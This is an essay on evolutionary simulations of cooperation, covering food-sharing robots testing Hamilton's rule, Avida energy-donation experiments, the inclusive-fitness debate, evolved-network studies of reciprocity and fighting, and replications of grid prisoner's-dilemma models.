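*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) uses robots based on Alice, a real wheeled robot 2 cm square and 4 cm tall. Eight robots and eight food items go into an arena 50 cm across, with one white wall and three black ones. A robot earns a reward by pushing a food item to a target zone at the white wall. Its sensors detect food, other robots and the colour of the walls.

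Each robot has a small neural network, a set of connected units that turns its sensor readings into actions. The readings feed three hidden units, which feed three outputs. Two outputs set the wheel speeds, and the third determines whether the robot keeps the reward for a delivered item or shares it equally among the other seven robots. The strengths of the network's 33 connections are set by 33 genes.

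Waibel and colleagues simulated the robots' physics because nobody can breed real robots for hundreds of generations. In earlier work they had loaded evolved genomes into real robots, which behaved much as the simulated ones did. The population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups of eight. In each generation every group foraged ten times for 60 seconds, and robots then passed on their genomes with a probability proportional to their rewards. Each gene had a 4% chance of mutating. The first generation had random genes, so its robots moved aimlessly and shared about half of the few items they delivered.

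The team controlled relatedness by cloning. The table shows how many copies of each genome a group contained and the chance that another member of a robot's group was its clone.

| Intended relatedness | Copies of each genome in the group | Chance that another member is a clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Eight different genomes | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3, 3 and 2 | 14/56 = 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 6, 1 and 1 | 30/56 = 0.54 |
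| 0.75 | 7 and 1 | 42/56 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 |

They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit (0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. Sharing became common whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare whenever it was smaller.

Two of the combinations show why. Suppose a shared item is worth 1 point in total to the other seven robots. With *c*/*b* at 0.25, a robot that keeps the item gets 0.25 points. With *r* at 0.75, seven robots in the group have genome A and one has genome B. When an A robot shares, six of the seven recipients are A robots, so copies of its genome receive 6/7 of a point, or about 0.86. When the B robot shares, copies of its genome receive nothing. The average over all eight robots is 0.75, so sharing gains a genome an average of 0.75 points for every 0.25 it gives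 up, and nearly all robots evolved to share.

When *r* was 0.25 and *c*/*b* was 0.75, sharing almost disappeared. A robot that kept an item gained 0.75 of a point. Six of the robots had two clones among the seven recipients and the other two had one, so sharing the item instead gave copies of the robot's genome 2/7 or 1/7 of a point, and 0.25 on average. The genome therefore lost an average of half a point each time a robot shared.

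When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, sharing and keeping were equally good. The average level of sharing stayed near one half, but the variance among populations was more than ten times that in the other treatments, as expected if chance alone was at work.

### How the robot experiment could have failed

The payoffs determined whether sharing was advantageous, but the robots' genes could still have prevented it from evolving accordingly. For example, if the mutations that improved foraging had also tended to switch on sharing, robots might have evolved to share even when it was disadvantageous. To see how much the same genes affected both behaviours, Waibel and colleagues took 4,000 robots from the last generation of each of the two treatments above. They changed one gene in each robot by a moderate amount and compared its behaviour before and after the change over 100 trials.

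A single mutation often had a large effect. In 40% of robots in one treatment and 44% in the other, it changed the amount of food collected by more than a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another gene. Hamilton's rule predicted the outcome even though these effects violated two assumptions behind its original derivation.

Waibel and colleagues also reported that genes commonly affected both foraging and sharing, but the evidence is uneven. In the treatment where sharing was common, 189 mutations significantly changed both behaviours, about three times as many as expected by chance. In the treatment where sharing was rare, only 54 did, compared with about 91 expected by chance.

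The network's layout also made sharing easy to adjust. Given the number of units, four of the 33 connections must lead only to the sharing output, so a mutation in one of those four genes can change sharing without affecting the wheels. A harder test would remove the sharing output and let robots help only through their movements, perhaps by pushing food towards one another.

Waibel and colleagues fixed the other parts of the inequality in advance, programming *c* and *b* as rewards and setting *r* by cloning. They also made the payoffs additive, so a shared item was worth the same to the others whether or not they shared too. All 1,600 robots competed across the whole population for places in the next generation, so helping a relative never strengthened a rival for the same spot. When offspring settle beside their parents, that effect can cancel the advantage of helping.

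The experimenters also chose the rule for turning rewards into offspring. *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* (Lichocki, Floreano and Keller, 2013) later described such rules as a key component that modellers often neglect.

### Programs that donate energy

The robots looked identical, had no memory and started each trial in random positions, so a robot that shared had to share with its whole group. Evolutionary psychologists are more interested in help that favours relatives over others. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of help with Avida, software in which the evolving organisms are short computer programs.

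An Avida organism has a genome of 100 instructions, which it executes to copy itself. Each copied instruction has a 0.75% chance of changing into another. The organisms live on a grid of 3,600 cells. When two are ready to reproduce, they swap sections of their copied genomes, and the offspring go into the parents' cells or neighbouring ones, replacing any occupant. Organisms with more energy execute their instructions faster, so they reproduce sooner.

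Clune and colleagues added instructions for donating energy to a neighbour. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave 50 to the recipient. No organism had these instructions at the start, so mutation had to insert them. An organism could make at most 100 donations. Each experiment consisted of 50 runs, in which several kinds of donation competed.

| Kind of donation | Who can receive it | What evolved |
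|---|---|---|
| Random | Any neighbour | Selection worked against it |
| Kin | A parent or offspring | Replaced random donation |
| Similarity | A neighbour whose genome is at least about 85% the same | Replaced kin donation |
| Green beard, threshold 1 | A neighbour that has made at least one such donation | Lost to similarity donation |
| Green beard, threshold 100 | A neighbour that has made 100 such donations | Replaced kin and similarity donation |
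| Matching beard colour | A neighbour that donates exactly as often as the donor | Replaced kin and similarity donation |

Random donation failed in Avida although recipients gained ten times what donors lost and neighbours were often relatives. In Hammond and Axelrod's model, agents that could not see colours still cooperated with their neighbours. Competition for space may explain the difference. In Avida, a neighbour that receives a donation may soon put its offspring in the donor's cell, whereas Hammond and Axelrod's agents could reproduce only into empty cells.

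Kin donation avoided much of this waste, and organisms evolved to donate nearly the maximum of 100 times. But kinship is an imperfect guide to shared genes, because offspring do not inherit all their genes from one parent. About a third of kin donations went to organisms that differed from the donor by more than 15 mutations. When organisms could detect similarity directly, they each made about 90 similarity donations and fewer than ten kin donations. At lower mutation rates, the advantage of donating by similarity shrank because most organisms were alike.

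Clune and colleagues expected a green-beard gene to do better still. Hamilton imagined such a gene and Richard Dawkins named it. It gives its bearer a visible mark, such as a green beard, and makes the bearer help others with the mark. Biologists have since found something similar in fire ants, whose workers kill queens that lack a particular set of genes, apparently recognising them by smell (Trubenová and Hager, 2019, *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects*). In Avida, a green-beard donation could go only to another green-beard donor, so the targeting seemed perfectly accurate.

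The green beard lost because an organism needed to donate only once to qualify for help from every other organism with the gene. In a population where all green beards donate twice, one that donates once receives more than it gives. Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations before an organism qualified. Organisms evolved to donate about as often as the threshold required. With a threshold of 100, the green beard beat the alternatives. So did the version with matching colours, in which mutations that changed an organism's generosity also changed its mark. Most of the organisms it helped would not have counted as similar.

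Help among relatives doesn't need a threshold. If an organism mutates to give less, only its close relatives keep donating to it. Its descendants may displace those relatives, but they are then surrounded by others that give little, and more generous families elsewhere on the grid outcompete them.

Avida produced a result its users had not predicted. They traced their mistake to a hidden assumption that a gene either produces altruism or does not, which ignored how much altruism each gene produces. Servedio and colleagues recommend formal models because they can expose such assumptions. *Suicidal selection*, another Avida study, considers how broadly to define kin when studying programmed cell death in single-celled organisms. Cheats can benefit from others' deaths if the definition is too broad, and mutants that carry the helpful gene may not benefit from it if the definition is too narrow.

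The experiments provide less evidence about how an organism might come to recognise its kin. In Avida, a single instruction identified parents and offspring without error and with no penalty to the organism. Tooby and Cosmides's hypothesis about foraging bands concerns the cues people use to tell who their relatives are, which the Avida setup left out.

### Can Hamilton's rule fail a test?

Shortly before the robot study came out, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) attacked the theory behind it in *The evolution of eusociality*. Eusocial species, such as ants and termites, live in colonies where most members are workers that do not reproduce. The standard explanation for this uses inclusive fitness, which adds an action's effect on the actor's own offspring to its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Nowak and colleagues argued that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. E.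 O. Wilson had once been one of the theory's main supporters.

*Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (2011), one of the replies to the critics, accused them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. According to Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, 137 biologists and other researchers signed it. Cosmides and Tooby were among the signatories.

Defenders and critics of Hamilton's rule were often arguing about different versions of it. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish a general version, which is always true, from an approximate version that assumes weak selection and a special version that needs other restrictive assumptions. In *Hamilton's rule and its discontents*, Birch suggests that the most charitable reading of the 2010 paper is that the special version almost never holds.

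An example with two full siblings (*r* = ½) shows how the versions differ. Helping reduces the helper's number of offspring by 1 and raises the sibling's by 1.8. If both help, their combined effort gives each another 0.9 offspring, just as two people can together lift something that neither could lift alone.

| | Sibling does not help | Sibling helps |
|---|---|---|
| Does not help | 0 | 1.8 |
| Helps | −1 | 1.7 |

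Someone who helps a sibling who does not help loses 1 and gives the sibling 1.8. Half of 1.8 is 0.9, which is less than 1, so Hamilton's rule predicts that helping cannot spread with these values. But a rare helper's sibling also helps half the time. The helper gets 1.7 when the sibling helps and loses 1 when it does not, an average of ½ × 1.7 − ½ × 1 = 0.35. Nearly everyone else gets 0, so helping spreads, contrary to the prediction.

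In the general version, *b* and *c* come from a regression. The researcher records who helped, whose partner helped and how many offspring each individual had, then fits the straight-line formula that best predicts offspring from helping. The slopes serve as the cost and the benefit. In this example, when helpers are rare, the fitted cost is 0.7 and the benefit is 2.1. The rule holds because half of 2.1 is 1.05, which is greater than 0.7. When nearly everyone helps, the fitted cost is 0.4 and the benefit is 2.4. Neither pair matches what a lone helper loses and provides.

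A rule of this kind cannot fail a test, which is the main complaint in *The general form of Hamilton's rule makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically* (Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues, 2017). *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) explains that the researcher must know how many offspring each individual had before fitting the line, and so already knows whether the trait increased.

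In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), the economist Matthijs van Veelen works out what a real test would require. He contrasts the regression with a counterfactual method, which defines the cost as how many fewer offspring an individual has if it cooperates than if it defects. With this definition the rule can fail, as in the sibling example, but only if the effect of helping depends on what others do. Four of twelve published tests on real organisms had reported violations. Van Veelen considers all four spurious, because the researchers had estimated costs and benefits with linear models, in which a violation is impossible. He thinks an experiment on the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* comes closest to a proper test, although the experimenters chose the mix of bacteria in each group instead of observing it in nature.

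Waibel and colleagues set their costs and benefits before evolution began, so they predicted the outcome rather than describing it afterward. But because their payoffs were additive, the kind of violation van Veelen describes could not occur. They tested whether evolution would follow the payoffs despite complex interactions between genes, and it did. They could have tested Hamilton's rule where critics expect it to fail by making an item worth more when both giver and receiver shared.

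Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, offers a way out of the dispute by adding terms to the inequality. For the two siblings, one extra term is enough:

½ × 1.8 + (½ + ½*p*) × 0.9 > 1.

Here *p* is the share of helpers in the population. The left side is 1.35 when helpers are rare and 1.8 when everyone helps, so helping always spreads. The cost, benefit and bonus keep their original values. Van Veelen shows that many such inequalities give the correct direction of selection for any population if researchers fit the values by regression. Even an inequality with no term for other individuals does this, so the fact that Hamilton's version is always true is no reason to prefer it. He concludes that biologists should stop asking whether the rule holds and find out how fitness depends on behaviour in each case. Allen welcomes the extra realism but notes that the new version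 does not predict the outcome of selection either.

Defenders of inclusive fitness value it mainly as a guide to forming hypotheses. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* concedes that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects on fitness are not additive. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, answer a different group of critics, who say that the theory cannot explain extreme altruism in termites. One of their methods for cases like the siblings divides the extra gain from mutual help equally between the partners. They also argue that evolution usually proceeds in small steps, for which the approximation works well.

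In a published review of van Veelen's article, a referee pointed out that biologists seldom estimate every term of Hamilton's rule. They more often compare species or populations to see whether relatedness matters, which tests the core idea of kin selection without distinguishing between its additive and non-additive versions. That idea is falsifiable, because if the robots had shared just as much with strangers as with clones, no choice of regression would have supported the claim that relatedness made the difference.

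Researchers still disagree about particular cases. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, examined the model from the 2010 paper and concluded that it neither refuted kin selection nor added new insights. The critics had by then explained that they did not consider relatedness unimportant, only that when it is high and constant, other factors determine which species become eusocial. Queller and colleagues replied that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since with *r* fixed only *b* and *c* can make a difference. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, accused the theory's defenders of "dubious mathematics".

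### From clones to families

When the robot study appeared, MIT Technology Review quoted Nowak as saying that it "tells us nothing" about whether the rule is correct for real biological systems. Waibel and colleagues thought the result did matter for real organisms, whose genes probably also have strong and interacting effects. They saw the robots' known costs and benefits as an advantage over field studies. Biologists cannot reliably measure the costs and benefits of helping in nature, and one of the main reasons is that its effects often depend on what others do. The same difficulty applies to people. Costello and colleagues could calculate how many extra nieces and nephews a childless uncle would need, but researchers studying people have no program that specifies the value of an hour's babysitting.

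Relatedness also means something different in these robot groups than in human families. A group of six clones and two outsiders has an average relatedness close to that of full siblings, but it contains no siblings. Six robots are grouped mostly with copies of themselves, and the other two have no relatives in the group. With additive payoffs, only the average matters. In van Veelen's analysis, however, two groups with the same average can evolve differently if the effects of helping depend on who else helps. They often do in human families, where relatives work together on tasks such as raising a child or building a house.

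Michigan State University's headline, *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, applies the Avida results to people. Biologists, however, define altruism by its effects, but Birch points out in *The philosophy of social evolution* that the everyday word refers to action motivated by concern for others. Robots that share food and Avida organisms have no such concern. Evolutionary psychologists want to explain that concern, including why it is stronger for a sister than for a cousin.

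The robots may be less relevant to evolutionary psychology than they seem. They evolved to help without recognising anyone because the experimenters had surrounded most of them with clones. Members of a foraging band lived with both relatives and non-relatives, so a tendency to help everyone nearby would often have benefited people who did not share the helper's genes. Avida is a closer match, since its organisms could choose whom to help and did best when they used the most accurate available indicator of shared genes.

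If human minds evolved in a similar way, people should respond to whatever cues best indicated kinship among their ancestors, perhaps including having grown up in the same household. They would then also feel affection for an adopted brother. But people who had learned to love the children they grew up with would feel the same affection, and neither experiment could distinguish between these two explanations.

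## Reciprocity and fighting among agents with evolved neural networks

The robots that shared food had one network output reserved for sharing, and the organisms in Avida had ready-made instructions for donating energy. An animal that helps a companion in nature has to notice that the companion is in trouble, go to it, do something useful and then return to its own activities. An animal that reciprocates must also take the companion's past behaviour into account. Some modellers have therefore given their agents only senses, simple actions and an evolving neural network, and observed which social behaviours evolved. André and Nolfi (2016) used this approach to study reciprocity in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, and found that reciprocity never evolved.

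### Robots that get stuck

According to game models, reciprocity should be common wherever partners meet repeatedly. Yet biologists have found few clear cases outside humans, and a review titled *Reciprocity* lists many researchers who have resisted the theory. André suspected that the models left out how brains produce behaviour, and the robots were a way to test this.

Two simulated robots, each 7 cm across, look for food in an arena one metre square. A robot eats by driving over a food item, and another item then appears elsewhere. Now and then a robot gets stuck and turns from green to blue. It breaks free after 2,000 time steps on average, or 400 if its partner comes within a centimetre and stays there. A robot moves freely for about 2,000 steps between breakdowns, so one that never gets help spends about half its time stuck. A robot that helps loses the food it could have collected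 during that time.

Each robot has proximity sensors, a colour camera and a neural network with 182 connections. The network outputs only the speeds of the robot's two wheels. Each robot goes through five trials of 20,000 steps, and the food it gathers determines its expected number of offspring.

André and Nolfi first evolved populations of 100 robots without memory for 500 generations. In ten runs the program paired every robot with a clone of itself, and in ten others with random members of the population. The clones evolved to stop foraging and free their partner when they saw it was stuck. Robots with random partners foraged well and hardly ever helped. The best of them helped less when they could see their partner than when André and Nolfi made it invisible, so they were avoiding it, probably because a robot that bumps into a stuck one has trouble getting loose.

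The next robots had a memory input that gave the share of past breakdowns in which their partner had rescued them. It started at its maximum, so a robot that simply followed it would begin by helping, as tit-for-tat does. Partners stayed together for the whole trial, so they did not need to recognise each other. Reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations with random partners. The robots did not help significantly more than those without memory, and they treated partners the same regardless of how often those partners had helped. They also collected less food, perhaps because the extra input disturbed the network.

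### Breeding a reciprocator

This failure may simply mean that the network could not produce reciprocity, or that reciprocity gave no advantage in this arena. André and Nolfi tested the first possibility by breeding robots for reciprocity. They set the memory input to full or to zero, rewarded robots for helping when it was full and penalised them for helping when it was zero. After 1,500 generations they had 800 genotypes, and they picked the one most likely to take over a population of selfish robots. This genotype, the Reciprocator, helped efficiently, and only when its memory input was high.

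They also bred a Selfish robot and a Helper that always helped, and measured how much food each type collected with each kind of partner.

| | Selfish partner | Helper partner | Reciprocator partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish collects | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper collects | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator collects | 147 | 203 | 173 |

Let *p* be the share of Reciprocators in a population that is otherwise Selfish. A Reciprocator averages 147 + 26*p* and a Selfish robot 152 + 8*p*, so the Reciprocator does better once *p* exceeds 5/18, or about 28%. (André and Nolfi give 27%.) This threshold is higher than in Axelrod and Hamilton's example, where tit-for-tat players needed only one meeting in twenty to be with their own kind.

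André and Nolfi then used these payoffs in a conventional game model in which a single mutation could turn any of the three types into any other. In a population of 10,000, Reciprocators became the majority and remained so. In a population of 100, the majority kept switching between Reciprocators and Selfish robots. Cooperation breaks down in the smaller population much as it does among tit-for-tat players, because Helpers spread among Reciprocators, and Selfish robots then exploit the Helpers.

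In a final control, populations evolved with their full networks while the program added about one bred Reciprocator per generation. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs, with a fairly high level of helping. A lone Reciprocator does worse than its selfish neighbours, so the early copies presumably spread by chance despite this disadvantage.

### The bootstrapping problem

Reciprocity could therefore exist and even prevail in this world, but it could not get started. When André and Nolfi examined the ten populations in which it had failed, they found a few robots that helped more when their memory input was high, but all of these had low fitness. Some were so drawn to their partner that they failed to eat, some collided with it and could not separate, and others were slow to free it. The bred Reciprocator avoided these faults because many mutations had jointly adjusted its foraging and its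 attention to its partner.

To see how many mutations conditional helping took, André and Nolfi bred more robots for it, this time also favouring similarity to the Selfish genotype. They obtained 62 reciprocators. These differed from the Selfish robot at 25 positions in the network on average, and the closest differed at 15.

Selection can usually build a complex trait because its crude early versions are already of some use. A crude reciprocator among selfish robots receives no help to return, and even the finished Reciprocator collects only 147 there, against 152 for a Selfish robot, so selection doesn't favour further mutations towards reciprocity. André and Nolfi call this a bootstrapping problem, and it arises whenever a trait is an advantage only if others already have a working version of it. A game model avoids the problem by letting one mutation produce a perfect tit-for-tat player,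 which then needs only a little luck to spread. The payoffs in the table favoured a majority of Reciprocators when one mutation separated the types, but the same robots produced none when they had to evolve the behaviour step by step, because the genotype mapped to behaviour differently in the two cases.

André and Nolfi call game models "misleading" on these grounds. The criticism is fair if someone uses the models to argue that reciprocity should arise easily, but it does not apply to the claim that reciprocity can last once it is common. Their figures support that claim, since among Reciprocators a Reciprocator collects 173 and a Selfish robot collects 160.

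They also tried two ways around the problem. When they started with a population of Helpers, selection removed helping before any of it became conditional. They then tested Axelrod and Hamilton's suggestion that reciprocity could begin among relatives. For 1,000 generations each robot had an even chance of meeting a clone or a random partner, and for another 1,000 it met only random partners. The robots hardly varied in how much they helped, so a robot could not use the help it received to tell whether its partner was a clone, and reciprocity again failed to evolve. André has proposed a more promising route, which these experiments did not test. If some helping already benefits the helper, and benefits it more when the partner helps too, then adjusting to the partner is useful from the start.

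People do reciprocate, so human ancestors must somehow have got past the barrier. Delton and colleagues began their simulation of generosity with agents that already practised reciprocity, which is a large assumption, judging by the robots. Ancestral primates may already have been able to remember individuals and learn from experience, so that few new mutations were needed. If so, reciprocity would depend more on general abilities than Cosmides's account of a specialised mechanism implies.

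### Fifteen mutations in which network?

One could object that André and Nolfi chose a genotype-to-behaviour map too. Their genome stores each of the 182 connection strengths as eight binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping. An offspring therefore has about 182 × 8 × 0.01 = 14.6 flipped digits, spread over roughly 14 connections, whereas the food-sharing robots had about 1.3 mutations per offspring.

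A robot typically differed from its parent at nearly as many positions as the closest reciprocator differed from the Selfish robot, so the obstacle was getting the right changes. There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose 15 connections out of 182, and only two million robots lived in the ten runs. Many combinations might work, but the chance of finding one by luck would still have been very small.

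Such a high mutation rate may also have made the problem worse, because a lineage that gained a useful first mutation would soon lose it. The runs in which reciprocity persisted don't settle this, since they had a fresh supply of Reciprocators in every generation. I would also be cautious about André and Nolfi's claim that the change takes at least 15 mutations, because that is only the shortest distance they found, measured from one particular selfish genotype.

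The layout of the network also matters. If it had included an output for helping, as the food-sharing robots' network did for sharing, a few mutations might have been enough to make help depend on memory. Other design choices made reciprocity easier than it would be for an animal, since the memory input kept track of past help and a stuck robot changed colour. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, notes that most studies with evolved robots translate genes directly into the robot's design. An animal's genes act through development, where one mutation might alter many connections in a coordinated way. Nobody knows how many mutations it would take to turn a selfish primate into a reciprocating one.

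The mutation scheme also affects results in game models. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), new strategies' probabilities of cooperating were first drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. When mutants' probabilities instead tended towards 0 or 1, more cooperation evolved, and the increase could be dramatic if agents rarely made errors. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that when populations are large and selection is strong, cooperation is almost complete over a broad range of mutation rates but declines sharply at very high rates.

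Another task provides the best evidence that the robot result is not a quirk of one network. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) evolved pairs of hunters that could catch a hare for 50 points, or catch a stag together for 500 points each. A hunter that caught a stag alone got nothing. In this game, known as the stag hunt, cheating brings no reward, and the only risk is that the partner may not join in. With these payoffs, hunting stags is better for any hunter with more than a one-in-ten chance of having a partner who does the same, so three stag hunters would be enough in their population of 20.

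All 30 populations of hare hunters switched to stags when a single gene determined which prey they hunted. When a neural network controlled the hunters, stag hunting evolved in only one of 30 runs, and stags made up less than 30% of the catch in that run. Successful pairs in other runs circled each other, which kept the partner in view while both closed in on the stag. A single mutation could hardly produce this behavior.

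Pairing each hunter with a clone helped only a little: four of 30 populations switched to stags. Reducing the number of prey from 18 to 6 also helped, because two hunters then more often reached the same animal by accident. With 30 prey, cooperation did not evolve. These hunters had only about two mutations per offspring, and Bernard and colleagues found no significant difference when they changed the number of hidden units. The study shows that the bootstrapping problem persists with a different network, a lower mutation rate and no reward for cheating, but it is not an independent check, because André took part in both studies.

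### Hawks, ravens and starlings

Turchin and Burtsev (2006), in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, used evolved networks to study fighting without a list of strategies or a payoff table. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, describes the set-up. The agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which receives a fixed amount of food at intervals. An agent can detect food and other agents in its own cell and in the cells ahead and to either side. It also senses its own energy reserve. A single layer of connections turns these readings into actions, and every action except eating uses energy.

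At the start, an agent eats if there is food in its cell, moves forward if there is food ahead, and otherwise divides. Its offspring begins in the same cell with half the reserve. All other connections start at zero, so an agent attacks only if mutations link attacking to something it senses. A successful attacker takes food from its victim.

Each agent also had a marker, a string of ten numbers inherited from its parent. In one set of simulations the agents could not detect markers, and in the other they could sense how much a neighbour's marker differed from their own.

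| Strategy that evolved | Could agents detect markers? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | No | Never attacks and tries to escape |
| Hawk | No | Attacks agents in neighbouring cells |
| Bourgeois | No | Stays in its own cell and attacks intruders |
| Cooperative dove | Yes | Leaves cells that hold similar agents, and ignores different ones |
| Raven | Yes | Leaves cells that hold similar agents, and attacks different ones |
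| Starling | Yes | Shares a cell with similar agents, which attack intruders together |

The first three are close to strategies that biologists had written by hand. The bourgeois agents behave much like the owners in Maynard Smith and Parker's contests, though Turchin and Burtsev do not list the opposite rule, under which owners give way, among the strategies that evolved. This agreement supports the older game models, because nobody had specified these strategies for the agents. The result also shows that the bootstrapping problem need not arise for aggression, because an agent that attacks clumsily can still gain some food, whatever the others do.

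The amount of food determined which strategies were possible. In poor cells a sedentary agent could not support itself and its offspring, so bourgeois agents did not evolve, and neither did starlings. In richer cells the bourgeois strategy took over when agents could not detect markers.

Cooperation depended on the markers. An inherited marker is a cue to kinship, like colour in Hammond and Axelrod's model, so the starlings' joint defence is best understood as kin altruism. Nothing in the table resembles reciprocity. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for parental care. Their agents evolved to feed their infants where infants had trouble surviving alone, but only if agents could recognise kin and kin tended to stay close together.

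Turchin and Burtsev also looked for packs that hunt together but found none. They thought this was most likely because the agents had no means of travelling as a group.

### Where the modeller's choices go

The missing packs show the limit of not listing strategies in advance. Turchin and Burtsev wrote that they had assumed only a set of senses and actions, which answers García and Traulsen's complaint that modellers pick strategies by hand. But the choice of senses and actions still defines a set of possible strategies, though one much larger than a modeller would have to write out by hand. These agents could evolve to fight because they had an attack action, and to favour relatives because they had a sensor for comparing markers.

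In Polyworld, a simulated world from the 1990s, agents' neural networks control moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking and two visual functions. According to *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), the program raises the energy cost of all behaviour when the population nears its upper limit. It lowers the cost, and may prolong agents' lives, when the population nears its minimum. This rule for keeping the population within bounds therefore partly determines how fiercely the agents must compete.

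In a larger and more recent world, how far agents could see affected how they fought. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, evolved populations that sometimes exceeded 60,000 agents, which had no goal and reproduced whenever they had gathered enough resources. An attack killed every agent in a square of nine cells in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the victims had been carrying. Agents that could see a square of seven by seven cells attacked infrequently, and about three quarters of their attacks succeeded, compared with about 31% for blind agents in the same world. Agents that saw only three by three cells behaved much like blind ones.

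Bejjani and colleagues then halved the damage each attack did. Attacks became much rarer, fewer of them were fatal, and the population grew. When they instead gave newborn agents less health and slower healing, agents again attacked less often, perhaps because the young had to concentrate on feeding.

Weaker weapons have the opposite effect in the hawk-dove game, where two hawks both risk injury. In this world, a full-strength attack kills immediately, so the victim cannot strike back. Greater deadliness therefore benefits whoever attacks first, as it did when Maynard Smith and Price made dangerous moves much more likely to injure. Anyone using such a world to study human killing would have to decide, from evidence outside the simulation, whether the typical killing is a duel or an ambush.

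*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) simulates programs that lack even a neural network. The simulation starts with 16,384 strings of random machine code, joins them in pairs and runs them. Each instruction uses a unit of energy, and a program reproduces only if it evolves code that copies it over its partner. One instruction steals energy, a fifth of which is lost in the transfer. Self-copying programs emerged and seldom stole, even though they met random partners and had no memory of earlier encounters.

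Jha and colleagues supplied the instruction for stealing, the energy lost in the transfer, the energy each instruction uses and a rule that programs with more energy run faster, although they write that "nothing in our substrate is designed by hand". They also show in a simplified model that one detail of timing can reverse the result. When two agents meet in this model, their energy determines which is more likely to replace the other with its own copy. A defector that meets a cooperator gains 3.5 units, while the cooperator loses 2. Defectors take over if the model compares the agents' energy after the encounter, but cooperators take over if it compares their energy from before the encounter, because the stolen units then come too late to help. In the machine-code world, "cooperation" means only not stealing, and a program that cooperates still reproduces by erasing its partner.

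Modellers also make choices without noticing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples, including an experiment on learning in which agents had to find out which objects were edible. The successful networks ignored the objects almost entirely, because food and poison always alternated and an agent could do perfectly by eating every other item. Karl Sims's simulated swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which exploited an error in the simulated physics. The researchers found these flaws because the results looked wrong, and they could much more easily have missed a flaw that produced believable reciprocity or warfare.

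Richer agents thus shift the modeller's influence to the design of bodies, senses and energy use, but I think they are still worthwhile. Researchers can measure how far an animal sees or how much energy it uses in a fight, but not whether its ancestors had tit-for-tat as an option. Modellers are also less likely to build in the desired answer by accident when nobody can foresee what a given body and set of senses will lead to. However, richer agents have far more settings to vary, and each takes longer to test. Bejjani and colleagues had time for only four runs of most settings, with each run taking up to 14 hours in the largest worlds.

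Running a simulation for longer may not produce the missing behaviours either. *Digital Genesis* (2015) observes that many digital worlds show a burst of interesting activity and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. It recommends basing models of energy, matter and the physical environment more carefully on ecological principles.

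## What happened when published simulations were run again

Unlike the large worlds of evolved agents, the older game models are so small that anyone can rebuild one from its published description and run it thousands of times, but few people have done so. Wilensky and Rand (2007) wrote in *Making Models Match* that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models had been reproduced only by their original developers. Rebuilding has already mattered here for models of one-shot generosity and ethnocentrism. In three other classic models, which deal with cooperation on a grid, giving to those who look alike, and punishment, a change that looked minor reversed the main result.

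### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992 Martin Nowak and the ecologist Robert May put the prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. Each cell holds an agent that always cooperates or always defects. It plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. Every cell then switches to the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Against a cooperator, a cooperator scores 1 and a defector scores 1.85 in the best-known version. Neither scores anything against a defector. Cooperators would die out if agents met at random, but on the grid they settled at about 32% of the population from most starting mixtures, in patterns that kept shifting.

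Cooperators survive because they outscore defectors along straight borders. A defector there has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. A cooperator across the border scores 6, with one point from each of its five cooperating neighbours and one from playing itself. The defectors along the border therefore become cooperators. Defectors advance at corners, where a defector can have five cooperating neighbours and score 9.25, more than the 9 scored by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

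Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that the program updated every cell at the same instant, whereas people in real societies seldom all act at once. Huberman and Glance started with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators and updated the cells one at a time, in random order. Within about a hundred generations, every agent was defecting.

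The straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why timing matters so much. If only one defector in the front row switches to cooperating, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and score 7.4. The new cooperator's best-scoring cooperating neighbour scores 7, so the new cooperator switches back at its next turn and the cooperators' advance stalls.

Huberman and Glance also tried basing each update on out-of-date scores. Cooperation returned, and there was more of it when the delay was longer.

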